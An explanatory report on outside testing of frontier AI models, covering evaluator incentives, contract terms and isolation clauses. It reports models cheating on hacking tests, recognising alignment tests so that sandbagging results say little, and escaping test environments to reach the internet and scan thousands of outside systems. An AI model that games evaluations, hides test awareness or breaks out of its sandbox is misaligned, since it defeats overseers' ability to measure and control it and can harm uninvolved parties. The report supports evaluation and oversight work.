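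METR said none of the figures was a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol wasn't far ahead of other leading models and couldn't fully automate AI research. It based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI progress. METR may well be right, but this evidence is weaker than its own measurement would be. The trend is also least reliable as evidence when a model has jumped ahead of it, and a developer would most want an outside evaluator to notice such a jump.

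The problem also appears outside METR's tests. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model examined sometimes tried to cheat in the institute's hacking tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates ranging from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. More capable models didn't consistently cheat more. AISI treats its figures as lower bounds because its automated monitor may have missed some attempts.

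Asking the models didn't reliably expose the cheating. They described what they had done as wrong less than half the time, and their chain of thought often didn't mention it. AISI therefore has people review transcripts, with help from an AI monitor, before it publishes capability results. As far as it knows, none of its published results came from a model cheating. But AISI warns that faster releases could leave evaluators too little time for this review.

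### Models that recognise the test

Apollo tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. The model had a reason to score below 50%, because a high score might lead OpenAI to remove some of its abilities or block its release. It scored 99.6%, but this offers little reassurance because in 52% of those runs the model's reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected a test of its alignment. In some runs, it called the exercise a sandbagging or deception test. Apollo found no such signs in the comparison runs, where the model had no reason to underperform.

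GPT-5.5 didn't sandbag on this test, but it might have answered honestly because it recognised what Apollo was looking for. OpenAI can't learn much from the result about what the model would do if it cared about the consequences and didn't suspect a test.

Claude Opus 4.6 posed a similar problem, and Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of it. According to Anthropic, Apollo saw no egregious misalignment in its preliminary tests, but the model often said that it was being tested. Apollo thought it couldn't learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, which would have taken significant time to develop. Apollo received its first checkpoint of the model on January 24, 2026, and Anthropic released the model on February 5, according to miclchen.

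A forum post, *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, argues that Anthropic should have treated Apollo's missing assessment as a warning but gave it little attention. The criticism is partly fair, because Anthropic released the model even though Apollo, a leading specialist in deception, had been unable to reach a conclusion. However, the post blames only evaluation awareness, and Apollo also cited the time it would need. With another month, Apollo might have found a way to test the model.

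A model that remarks less often on being tested may still recognise tests. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2* quotes Anthropic's caution that Opus 4.6 could often recognise a test without saying so, even though the company's measure of such remarks had improved since Opus 4.5. Similarly, METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's obvious misbehaviour somewhat reassuring because OpenAI had caught and reported it. If a future model misbehaved much less, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection, and ordinary tests before release couldn't determine whether it had.

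### When should an evaluator report "requirement not met"?

An evaluator shouldn't withhold a number just because it is uncertain. If every reasonable way of treating the data gives the same answer to the client's question, the evaluator can report the result with its range. Otherwise, the evaluator should say that the evaluation hasn't met the requirement and explain why.

METR's figures for GPT-5.6 Sol could answer some questions about the model's time horizon but not others. If a developer asked whether it was longer than 4 hours, the evaluator could answer yes, because the estimates from all three treatments of cheating are above 4 hours and even the lowest confidence interval starts at 5 hours. If the developer asked whether it was longer than 50 hours, METR's standard method would suggest no and the other two would suggest yes. The standard method's estimate of 11.3 hours would look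 like an answer, but it would mostly reflect the decision to count cheating as failure.

The same approach works for results that aren't numbers. UK AISI could report that it had broken the safeguards on an early version of GPT-5.5, but any requirement to verify the final version remained unmet. Apollo could report what it saw in its preliminary tests of Opus 4.6, but not whether the model was aligned. Anthropic made the same distinction when it wrote that Apollo's testing shouldn't count as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

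A verdict of "not met" could bury useful information or sound as if the model had failed. Evaluators can avoid this by publishing partial results alongside the verdict and stating what prevented a full answer. If they ran out of time, a longer test is needed; if the model recognised the test, they may need deeper access or a different method. METR did much of this for GPT-5.6 Sol by publishing all three estimates and explaining why it didn't trust any of them.

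## Does it matter who chooses and pays the evaluator?

An evaluator who reports "requirement not met" gives the customer bad news, perhaps days before a release, and the customer may choose someone else next time. Economists call this a principal–agent problem, in which one party (the principal) hires another (the agent) to do work that the principal can't fully observe. A developer can count the prompts an evaluator ran and see whether the report arrived on time. But it can't easily tell whether the evaluator spent two weeks looking for the model's strongest performance or gave up after a day, because both could end in a report that the model failed.

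A developer can't see how carefully an evaluator works, so if it wants the truth, it needs some way to encourage careful work. The same problem lets a developer buy a shallow test that looks thorough if it would rather not know the truth.

### Paying for what the client can count

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied agents who have several tasks, only some of which the principal can measure. For example, if a school pays teachers according to test scores, they may work harder on the tested skills but neglect students' curiosity and creative thinking.

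An evaluator might face a similar choice between delivering prompts, which the client can count, and elicitation, which it can't. Let *p* and *d* be the weekly hours the evaluator spends on prompts and elicitation. Suppose it is content to work 40 hours a week for a fixed fee, and that working more or less is as bad for it as losing (*p* + *d* − 40)² dollars.

With a fixed fee alone, the evaluator works 40 hours and doesn't mind how to divide them. The client can ask for 10 hours on prompts and 30 on elicitation, and get them. Now suppose the client adds a bonus of $20 for each hour's worth of prompts. The evaluator will choose the hours that maximise

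20*p* − (*p* + *d* − 40)²

Moving an hour from elicitation to prompts earns the evaluator another $20 and leaves the burden unchanged, so the evaluator moves every elicitation hour to prompts. Even a bonus of $1 an hour would have this effect. With *d* at zero and a $20 bonus, the best choice of *p* is where 20 = 2(*p* − 40), which gives 50 hours. The client pays $1,000 in bonuses and gets ten more hours of work, but no elicitation.

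Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a general version of this result. If the work is worthless without the task that the client can't measure, the best contract of this type is a fixed fee with no bonus. They suggest this is why home renovation contracts rarely reward builders for finishing on time, even though delays are common. The homeowner can't measure attention to detail, and a bonus for speed would discourage it.

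The result assumes that the evaluator finds an hour on either task equally burdensome. If running many prompts made elicitation easier by showing the evaluator where to look for hidden abilities, a bonus for prompts might improve both. The result also assumes that the client cannot measure elicitation at all, whereas a real client can at least read the logs. Finally, it assumes that the evaluator is willing to do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus, since otherwise a fixed fee would buy nothing.

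Professional motivation makes the last assumption plausible for many evaluators. It can also protect elicitation directly, because someone who enjoys finding out what a model can do might value an hour of elicitation at more than $20, so the bonus wouldn't tempt them away from it. The client would then have to make the prompts a condition of payment, which is easy because the client can count them.

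Reputation is less dependable. A shallow test will damage an evaluator's reputation with the public only if someone later shows that the model could do more. A reputation among developers for being easy to satisfy might even bring in work.

### The Gujarat trial

The Indian state of Gujarat had this problem with its environmental audits. Since 1996, it has required many heavily polluting factories to hire an auditor every year to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. An audit firm could work for the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify auditors who filed inaccurate reports. Yet plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, although a proper one cost around 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common type. This suggests that some auditors weren't taking all the measurements.

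Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years. Their sample was all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They chose 233 plants at random for the new system and left 240 in the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant.
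- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers call these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, while the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

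In the old system, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the legal limit. False reports were especially common for particulates, the fine solids in smoke from the plants' boilers. Auditors reported that 7% of particulate readings were over the limit, but the back-checks found 59%.

The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. The plants also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. Duflo and colleagues found that audit firms working in both systems at once reported higher pollution at their plants in the new system, so the improvement didn't come only from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. Some false reporting continued in the new system, where 39% of the auditors' particulate readings were just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

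The trial can't show how much each part contributed, because every plant in the new system got all of them. The researchers argue that the parts depend on one another. A generous fee won't stop a plant from paying for a false report if nobody checks the readings. Checks are a weak incentive if the auditor still needs the plant to rehire it, and random assignment won't help if the fee doesn't cover the cost of the work. The back-checks also changed the problem that Holmstrom and Milgrom describe, because they let the regulator measure accuracy and therefore pay auditors for it.

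### What carries over to AI

A flat fee that covers the cost of a proper test would be the easiest part to copy. The client could work out the cost of the staff, tokens and attempts the test needs, and pay that amount whatever the result.

Random assignment would be harder. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial, all certified for the same job. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the specialised AI evaluators, including government institutes, probably have only a few hundred full-time staff working on the most advanced models. Many of these organisations cover a single subject, so assigning SecureBio, for example, to a test for scheming would make no sense. A random choice between two hacking specialists would still have some value, because the developer couldn't drop one for reporting unfavourable results.

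The back-checks are the hardest part to transfer to AI evaluation. In Gujarat, both teams measured the same pollutants in the same places with the same technology, so a large gap was good evidence of a false report. But two honest AI evaluators can get very different results because they use different harnesses or budgets, or disagree about what counts as a "hardened" target. Paying evaluators to agree with a second team could also discourage good work, because an evaluator who discovered an ability the second team missed would look inaccurate and earn less.

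Gujarat's regulator was also willing to act on what it learned. In the year before the trial, about 10% of the plants had their water or electricity cut off at least once as a penalty. AI developers have less reason to fear an honest report, since the EU's enforcement powers are new, and California and New York don't require outside tests.

Finally, many auditors in Gujarat were making up their readings, and nothing comparable has come to light among AI evaluators. Pressure on AI evaluators is more likely to lead to narrower tests or gentler wording, which would be harder to detect and might respond differently to a change in payment. Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other sectors. The trial is strong evidence that how auditors are chosen and paid can affect what they report, but it doesn't show how large the effect would be in AI.

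### Who pays AI evaluators now

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or by covering the cost of using its models, for example with API credits. It says payment never depends on the results, and some assessors decline it. The policy rules out the most obvious conflict of interest, but an evaluator may still worry about whether OpenAI will hire it again, which is the same reason Gujarat's auditors had to please the plants they audited.

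Evaluators disagree about whether to accept such money. Apollo Research thinks they should be paid like professionals in more established industries, and generally asks its clients for the market price. According to Apollo's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it turns down work if the fee depends on the outcome, doesn't take separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate, and bars employees with a financial interest in an organisation from taking part in its evaluation.

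METR takes no money from AI companies and can't accept donations from employees of the leading developers. Most of its funding comes from foundations and individuals, and it has a small contract with the EU's AI Office. Elizabeth Barnes, METR's founder, wrote in an earlier forum post that METR was then open to donations from some of these employees, as long as the donations made up less than half of its funding. She also acknowledged that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives", partly because developers gave it free access to their models.

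Free access still puts pressure on an evaluator. According to NPR, METR has disclosed that it has a reason to stay on good terms with AI companies because it uses their products for free and works with their unreleased models.

METR has also said that its need for good relationships with developers affected its 2026 report on four companies' internal use of AI. It let each company withdraw without public notice until that company had approved the use of its confidential information. In some cases, it left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. A careful evaluator might cut such a claim even without that need, and METR stands by its conclusions.

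Developers' control over access also lets them change the terms of a test, no matter who pays the evaluator. According to NPR, SecureBio and OpenAI agreed on five business days for SecureBio to evaluate GPT-6 Astra. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work, and then got only four days.

Other business with the developer can also create a conflict of interest. Accenture, whose staff are to evaluate Anthropic's models from inside the company, has a separate arrangement to promote Anthropic's tools to businesses. NPR found that the two companies' press releases about the evaluation didn't mention that arrangement. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, point to Enron's auditor, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which ignored signs of fraud at the energy company while earning millions in consulting fees from it. Nobody has shown that Accenture's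 other work has influenced its evaluations. Still, a promise that the evaluation fee won't depend on the results offers little protection if the evaluator could lose a more valuable contract with the same client.

### The FrontierMath dispute

In November 2024, the research nonprofit Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. OpenAI had funded it, but according to a forum post by bruce, the public didn't learn this until December 20, the day OpenAI announced its o3 model. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known either.

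Epoch AI's arrangement with OpenAI drew criticism in early 2025. Epoch responded with a fuller account, *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, which explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. OpenAI could also see the solutions, except those to 50 problems that Epoch was still finalising.

Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement publicly. It asked before the November announcement but received permission only in time for o3. The agreement did allow Epoch to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was sponsoring their work, so the contract doesn't explain why many contributors were unaware that any AI company was involved. Epoch accepts that it should have communicated with them more systematically. Contributors who didn't want to help an AI company test its models could have turned down the work if they had known.

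Epoch probably had little room to favour its funder, OpenAI, in the scoring, since answers to these problems are either right or wrong. OpenAI's access to the solutions was a more serious concern. Epoch doesn't accuse OpenAI of training its models on them, but outsiders couldn't rule this out. The set of 50 was meant to let Epoch test models on problems whose solutions no developer had seen.

Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and access to data before they took part, and to disclose both publicly. It now publishes a list of its funders and clients. Epoch AI's *Funders* shows that it has continued to work for developers, including Google DeepMind, xAI and OpenAI. OpenAI commissioned an audit of FrontierMath's data in 2026. When Epoch chooses projects, it considers whether it will have full editorial independence.

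The list is a clear improvement, but it gives no amounts for paid work, so readers can't tell how much Epoch depends on any one developer. Epoch also invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks, within a diversified portfolio. Apollo can keep an employee with a financial interest out of an evaluation, but that solution doesn't work when the organisation itself holds the investment.

### Would a different payer help?

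Several proposals would take the choice of evaluator, the payment or both away from the developer. Most would leave it in control of access:

| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator? | Who pays? | Who controls access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary contract | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Evaluator funded by donations | The developer and evaluator agree to work together | Donors | The developer |
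| Pooled fund | The fund | Developers jointly, perhaps with donors | The developer, unless the fund's rules require access |
| Assignment by a third party | The third party | The developer or a pool | The developer, unless a law requires access |
| Evaluation arranged by the European Commission | The Commission | The Commission | The Commission can demand access |

#### Pooled funds

Koivula and Tlaie propose that leading developers pay about 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund, which would select and pay the evaluators. They estimate that each company would contribute $10 million to $50 million at 2025 spending levels. Two contributions at the top of that range would exceed UK AISI's annual budget, which Brundage and colleagues put at £66 million.

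Competitors that pool their money may face antitrust problems, so Koivula and Tlaie want an independent nonprofit to run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. They suggest that the Frontier Model Forum could provide the initial funding. Since the Forum's members are developers, the fund would need firm rules to stop them from jointly influencing its choices. If contributions were voluntary, a developer that disliked an evaluator's findings could stop paying. A compulsory levy would prevent this but would require a law.

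Koivula and Tlaie would also require evaluators to change clients after a set period. Gujarat had such a rule under its old system, but auditors still filed false reports. In a field with so few specialists, rotation could also force out the people who know a developer's models best.

#### Assignment by a third party

A regulator or independent body could choose the evaluator even if the developer still paid a fixed fee. The developer could no longer look for a lenient evaluator, but it might have to give an unreleased model to an organisation it didn't trust or that also worked for a competitor. As a compromise, the regulator or independent body could approve several evaluators in advance, after checking their security and conflicts of interest, and choose one at random for each test. This would work best for hacking tests, where there are already several candidates, and worst in subjects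 with only one experienced evaluator.

#### Government payment

A government institute doesn't need a developer's money, and the European Commission can compel a developer to provide access. But governments have their own interests. US CAISI has renegotiated some of its testing agreements to suit new political priorities, and a government may want a domestic developer to succeed. Brundage and colleagues also warn against relying entirely on governments for the necessary expertise, staff and speed.

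#### Donors and insurers

Donations let evaluators work without commercial or political clients, but Koivula and Tlaie consider them too unpredictable and too small to support the whole field. They can also make an evaluator dependent on a single donor. Epoch gives figures for roughly $50 million in large donations, of which about $48 million came from Coefficient Giving. Developers may want evaluators to find their models safe, but a donor who worries about AI risk may not want to hear that.

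Insurers could also pay evaluators. Brundage and colleagues like the idea because an insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk. But an insurer cares mainly about the losses it has to cover, and Koivula and Tlaie think possible AI disasters would be difficult to insure because of their scale. They argue that clear liability laws would have to come first.

Brundage and colleagues don't recommend any particular way of paying auditors, because there is so little evidence about the alternatives. A trial like the one in Gujarat would be hard to run in AI, because Duflo and colleagues could compare hundreds of plants, whereas only a handful of companies build the most advanced models.

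## Which contract terms help requirements to be met?

Somebody had to check the internet connection in Irregular's test environment, and a contract can assign that check to a named person and set a time for it. Changing who paid Irregular wouldn't have closed the connection. No developer has published the contracts behind the 2026 tests, so the evidence on which terms work comes mainly from practices that companies and governments adopted afterwards, and from older industries with a similar problem.

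### The parts of an evaluation contract

| Term | What the parties agree | Example for an outside hacking test |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | What the test should find out, and which systems the model may attack | The simulated network at a list of addresses, and nothing else |
| Division of responsibilities | Who does each job | The evaluator builds the network, the developer writes the prompt, and an engineer at each company checks the other's work |
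| Acceptance criteria | When the work is complete and good enough to pay for | 59 attempts per scenario, with full logs |
| Verification before work starts | Which conditions someone must check before the first run | The test machines can't reach the internet |
| Change control | Which changes need notice or approval | A new checkpoint needs written agreement |
| Stop conditions | What ends a run, or the whole test | The model contacts a system that isn't on the list |
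| Incident notice | Who hears about a problem, and how soon | The evaluator tells the developer within four hours |
| Inspection rights | What the client may examine | Network settings and run logs |
| Flow-down clause | Which terms the evaluator must impose on its subcontractors | A hosting company must meet the same isolation terms |

Acceptance criteria should cover the evaluator's work, not the findings. An evaluator who is paid only for a clear answer has a reason to give one, even when "requirement not met" would be more accurate.

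A contract needs to divide each joint duty into separate tasks and name who is responsible for each one. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists contract terms for developers that let outsiders use their models, including breach notices, data deletion and expiry dates for access, and makes the developer and evaluator jointly responsible for every term. This is reasonable in principle, but each side can easily leave a joint duty to the other, as apparently happened with checking Anthropic's prompt against Irregular's environment.

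The same paper, published in May 2026 after workshops with developers, evaluators and security specialists, also shows what people worried about before the incidents. Its seven categories of risk include model theft, leaked credentials and accidental exposure of secrets, but none covers a model that leaves its test environment and attacks an uninvolved party. A developer could therefore have followed the paper closely and still had no contract clause on isolating the test from the internet.

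Many contracts require an evaluator to report an incident only if it affected that customer's test. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, a commentary for security buyers, argues that an evaluator should also report a serious defect in any configuration the customer's runs used, even if it was found during someone else's test. The customer could then ask which of its past runs had used the faulty setup. To be able to answer, the evaluator would keep a dated record of each run, including the environment version, the network rules actually in force and the model's safeguard settings. With such a record, Anthropic could have looked up every test with internet access and would probably have found its fourth incident in July.

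The notice should also cover faults that have done no harm yet. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which is voluntary US guidance, defines a "near-miss" as an event that presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident without causing one. An open connection that no model has used would fit this definition. If Irregular's contracts had required notice of near-misses, and someone had spotted the connection in January, the developers could have heard about it before any serious attack.

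### What Anthropic asked its evaluators to do

On August 31, 2026, Anthropic published a set of practices for outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. It had asked all of them to commit to the practices, and said it was following them internally too. Each one answers a failure from that summer:

| Practice | Failure it answers |
|---|---|
| No internet access by default. The environment connects only to the model's API (the interface for sending it requests), and the access keys stay outside | Models in Irregular's environment could reach the open internet |
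| The evaluator verifies this configuration before every evaluation | Nobody noticed the open connection for about six months |
| The model tries to break out of the environment before testing begins, under close human supervision | OpenAI's models escaped through an unknown software flaw and reached Hugging Face |
| The evaluator confirms that the challenge is solvable | An Anthropic research model couldn't reach the system it was meant to attack, so it scanned about 9,000 others |
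| Every prompt states what is in and out of scope, as instructions | Anthropic's prompt told Claude that it was offline and set no limits on where it could look |
| A monitor that knows the scope watches the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, alerts a human and ends any run that breaks the rules | Anthropic found the attacks weeks or months later, and UK AISI took three days |

Anthropic's rule about instructions is that prompts should say "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If someone leaves a connection open, the second wording becomes false, which gives a model that believes the prompt a reason to treat any real website as part of the simulation. The first wording applies whether or not there is a connection.

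Mythos 5's behaviour in Anthropic's reruns suggests that better wording won't restrain every model. *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), Australian government guidance published in November, warns evaluators not to rely solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. It also advises them to test their emergency shutdown procedures, which matters because a stop condition is of little use if nobody can stop the run.

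Monitoring is prone to false alarms because a hacking test consists of suspicious behaviour. Irregular says that existing tools flag most of the legitimate attacks. It reports fewer than one incident in 10,000 advanced simulations. At that rate, a monitor that wrongly flagged 1% of proper runs would raise about 100 false alarms for each real one. If every alarm ended the run, the evaluator would lose those 100 valid attempts, and the model could look weaker than it is. Isolation makes monitoring much easier. In an environment that should connect only to the model's API, any other outgoing traffic is a violation, so the monitor doesn't need to distinguish legitimate hacking from illegitimate hacking.

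Anthropic allows exceptions for tests that need the internet, and will work with the evaluator to decide whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that goes out of scope. This condition is sensible, but it sets no numerical threshold for "reliably". With so many false alarms, the two companies could easily disagree about whether a monitor is good enough.

The published practices leave out several ordinary contract terms: a deadline for telling Anthropic about an incident, a right for Anthropic to inspect the environment, a rule for subcontractors, and a consequence for an evaluator who skips a check. Anthropic's private agreements may cover all of these. The company had already resumed outside hacking tests under the practices when it published them.

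Governments have since arrived at much the same list. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute tightened its internet access controls, added real-time monitoring and reassessed its test design before resuming most of its work around the start of October. The American guidance recommends a strict allowlist (the only addresses a model may contact), with any necessary traffic passing through a monitored gateway. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that operators should confirm that the monitors, allowlists and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting agents after an incident.

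### What came of two promises made in August

OpenAI and Irregular each promised to improve how they set up tests. OpenAI said on August 4 that it would review its approach to outside testing "in the coming weeks". The review would cover how it identifies risky evaluations and agrees on their scope, how it assesses requests for internet access, and what it expects on isolation, credentials, monitoring, stop conditions and incident notices. Irregular planned a narrower change, a clearer process for documenting each test's setup, assumptions and parameters with its customers.

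OpenAI's list resembles a contract's table of contents, while Irregular's plan deals more directly with the apparent misunderstanding over internet access. A shared setup document with a line for network access would have made Irregular and each customer write down "on" or "off". But it wouldn't have revealed a wrong setting, which Irregular's latest account suggests was the problem. EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026) reports that chief executive Dan Lahav said in November that the isolation controls had not been configured for the tests.

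Neither company appears to have published the result of its promise by early December. In September OpenAI issued principles for outside assessments. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti* says these include clearly defined and agreed requests and access in proportion to the task. In November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies models' internal workings. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* says their assignments concern alignment, monitoring and training. None of the assignments is a hacking test, and OpenAI hasn't presented the principles or the agreements as the outcome of the August review.

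Irregular also promised a white paper on safe testing, including standards for internet access, but gave no date. Alan Woodward, the Surrey computer scientist who criticised its report, told The Record that the company had named nobody responsible for the fixes and given no criteria outsiders could use to verify them. UK AISI handled its own promise better. It named three changes, kept its riskiest tests on hold until it had made them, then reported what it had done and said that work remained.

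### Turning "isolated" into a clause

"The environment must be isolated" sounds strict, but it leaves almost everything open. The environment can't be completely cut off, because the model usually runs on the developer's servers and the test machines have to reach it. The sentence also names nobody to check the isolation and no time for doing so. A usable version could read as follows, with time limits that the parties would adjust to the job:

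1. The test machines may connect only to the model's API, at the address in the setup document. The evaluator blocks all other outgoing traffic, including connections for software downloads and logging.
2. An engineer at the evaluator who did not build the environment checks it within 24 hours before the first run, and again after any change to the machines, the network or the harness. A named engineer at the developer may watch or repeat the check.
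3. From a test machine, with the same permissions as the model, the engineer tries to open a public website by name and by numerical address, download a package from a public repository, and send a message to an internet server that the developer controls. Every attempt must fail, and a request to the model's API must succeed. The engineer then runs the same script on an ordinary online computer, where every attempt must succeed.
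4. The engineer records the date, the version of the environment, the network rules and the output of both scripts. The developer receives this record before the first run, and the evaluator keeps it for two years.
5. If an attempt to get online succeeds, no run may start until the evaluator has fixed the fault and repeated the whole check. If a forbidden connection opens during testing, the evaluator stops every run in that environment, preserves the logs and tells the developer within four hours. It also lists all earlier runs that used the same configuration. Testing resumes only when both named engineers have signed a new record.

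Running the script on an online computer tests whether the script itself works. A script with a mistyped web address, for example, would fail everywhere and make an open environment look sealed. Because the developer controls the server, it can check whether a message arrived without relying on the evaluator's account.

The ban on extra connections for downloads and logging addresses a problem developers have already had. SC Media notes that OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face through a flaw in a proxy for downloading software packages. OpenAI then reduced the outside connections in its own training and testing environments but kept some for logging, metrics and authentication. Its red-teaming agents found weaknesses in almost all of those services, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. In September, a model in a supposedly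 offline OpenAI training environment got onto the web and reached another company's chatbot.

A script like this would probably have caught the fault at Irregular in minutes, provided that it ran on the machines the models later used. It would not have caught the Hugging Face breach, where a model could reach the internet only by finding an unknown flaw. To catch that kind of flaw, the evaluator needs Anthropic's other check, in which the model itself tries to escape. The script also would not have revealed the misconfigured router in UK AISI's Zero Energy test, which let the models skip part of the simulated network without reaching the internet. The parties would need a separate check that the internal barriers work.

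### What US defence contracts show about flow-down clauses

A developer's contract with an evaluator doesn't bind the evaluator's subcontractors, so the evaluator has to pass the terms on. The US Defense Department has long required its contractors to do this for cybersecurity. Its contract clause DFARS 252.204-7012 required companies that held certain sensitive but unclassified information to meet 110 security requirements by the end of 2017. They also had to put the clause into contracts with subcontractors that handled the information. For years, the department mostly relied on companies' own assurances that they complied.

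In July 2019, the department's inspector general reported that the contractors it examined were not consistently meeting the requirements, including basic ones such as strong passwords and multifactor authentication. The auditors chose a small sample of contractors, so the audit doesn't give a failure rate for the whole industry. The department's contracting offices had no process for verifying a company's systems before awarding a contract. A 2023 report by the inspector general, drawing on five audits since 2018, again found that officials had failed to verify compliance.

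A company's own assessment can be very inaccurate. According to the US Justice Department, the contractor MORSECORP reported a score of 104 in January 2021, on a scale from −203 to 110. An outside consultant told the company in July 2022 that its score was −142. MORSECORP didn't correct the score until June 2023, after the government had served a subpoena, and agreed in 2025 to pay $4.6 million in a settlement. The written requirement was still useful, because it gave the government grounds to recover money once someone had found the discrepancy.

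The Defense Department responded to the wider problem with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). For much of the sensitive work, companies will need a three-year certificate from an accredited outside assessor and must confirm each year that they still comply. A lead contractor must make sure that a subcontractor has the right CMMC status before awarding it the work. The department began adding CMMC terms to new contracts on November 10, 2025, at first mainly requiring self-assessments. Its rule makes outside certification a general condition for the relevant contracts from November 10, 2026, and full implementation is due in 2028.

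This is good evidence that a flow-down clause alone doesn't secure compliance, even when the customer is as powerful as the Pentagon. It doesn't yet show that certification works, because the certificates are too new. The phase that brings in outside certification also comes almost nine years after the original deadline, a delay that would likely be too long for AI developers.

Certification would suit only some of an AI evaluator's duties. An assessor could usefully check every few years how the evaluator vets its staff and stores its credentials. But a certificate issued last year is not evidence that a test machine is offline today, so the network needs a fresh check before each evaluation. Subcontractors also need to be checked before each evaluation. For example, FAR.AI, which leads the European Commission's consortium on weapons risks, could ask each member for the record of its checks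 before testing began, as well as a signed agreement to the Commission's terms.

### What strict terms cost

In a 48-hour job, the short end of Irregular's usual range, an hour on the network script would take about 2% of the time, which seems acceptable. Letting the model try to escape for a full day would take half. Anthropic suggests doing this testing at length before any evaluations begin, and an evaluator could do much of it between jobs, once for each version of its environment. But a new model may find a way out that the last one missed, so some of this testing has to wait until the checkpoint arrives.

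The cost would be hardest on small evaluators. The Defense Department estimated that a small company's outside CMMC assessment would cost a little over $100,000. A nonprofit with one team of biologists can't spread such a bill over many contracts the way a large consulting firm can. Hurel and colleagues suggest a mandatory security check before an evaluator gets access, which could also burden small evaluators most. Developers could pay for the checks or supply a ready-made environment. But an evaluator using the developer's environment would depend on the developer even more, and a single fault in a shared environment could spoil many tests at once, as happened at Irregular.

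Isolation can also make a hacking test less realistic, as Irregular argues. This argument holds for a test of how well a model can research a real company from public sources, but it is weaker for most other tests. OpenAI now says that live internet access isn't necessary for "most evaluation", and Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* describes the "offline world" of stored web pages that OpenAI built for its agents. UK AISI had wanted its agents to be able to download tools, but an evaluator can copy the tools into the environment beforehand instead.

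The contract should let the evaluator leave out an instruction or set a task that can't be solved within scope when the aim is to study the model's behaviour, as long as the environment has passed its isolation check. If a model obeys the instruction "You should not access the internet", the developer still doesn't know whether it would leave strangers alone without being told. Anthropic's own simulated task, which the model could solve only by going out of scope, broke the rule that every challenge should be solvable. It was still a good test, and nobody outside could get hurt because the task was simulated.

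Strict terms could also limit an evaluator's freedom to choose its own methods. If the evaluator needed approval for every change to a prompt or a harness, the developer could block the line of attack most likely to embarrass it, or delay the work by taking a week to answer. The contract can avoid this by requiring approval only for changes that affect who might be harmed, such as new network access, new credentials or a longer list of systems to attack. The evaluator would record any other changes but wouldn't need approval for them.

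## What may evaluators see and publish, and who decides?

Even when evaluators are free to choose their methods, the developer usually decides what they can see and has some control over what they publish. In 2026, some evaluators won the right to publish without the developer's approval, or at least to tell readers that something had been left out. OpenAI's chief executive promised outsiders much wider access than the company's later agreements gave them.

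### OpenAI's contract terms in 2025

In November 2025, OpenAI published several clauses from its contracts with organisations that test its models before release. The main confidentiality clause covers three things:

1. whatever the evaluator learns about OpenAI's business, products, technology or research while doing the work
2. the evaluator's own "work product", which would include its test results
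3. the terms of the contract

The evaluator must keep all of this secret and may use it only to do the job. A separate clause lets the evaluator use its results non-commercially for research, publication and teaching. It requires the evaluator to get written permission before disclosing anything confidential, and OpenAI to review the text and approve it in writing before publication.

Results on unreleased models are the most restricted. The contract treats everything an unreleased model produces, and any work product that comes from using it, as confidential. A model counts as unreleased if that version isn't public on the date the evaluator proposes to publish. Suppose an evaluator tests an early checkpoint in March, OpenAI releases a later version in April, and the evaluator wants to publish in May. Read literally, the contract still makes the March results confidential, because OpenAI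 never released that checkpoint.

OpenAI said in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025) that it had given outside testers both early checkpoints of o3 and the final release candidates. If a problem had appeared only in the early checkpoints, a contract with this clause would have let OpenAI stop the testers from describing it even after o3 was public.

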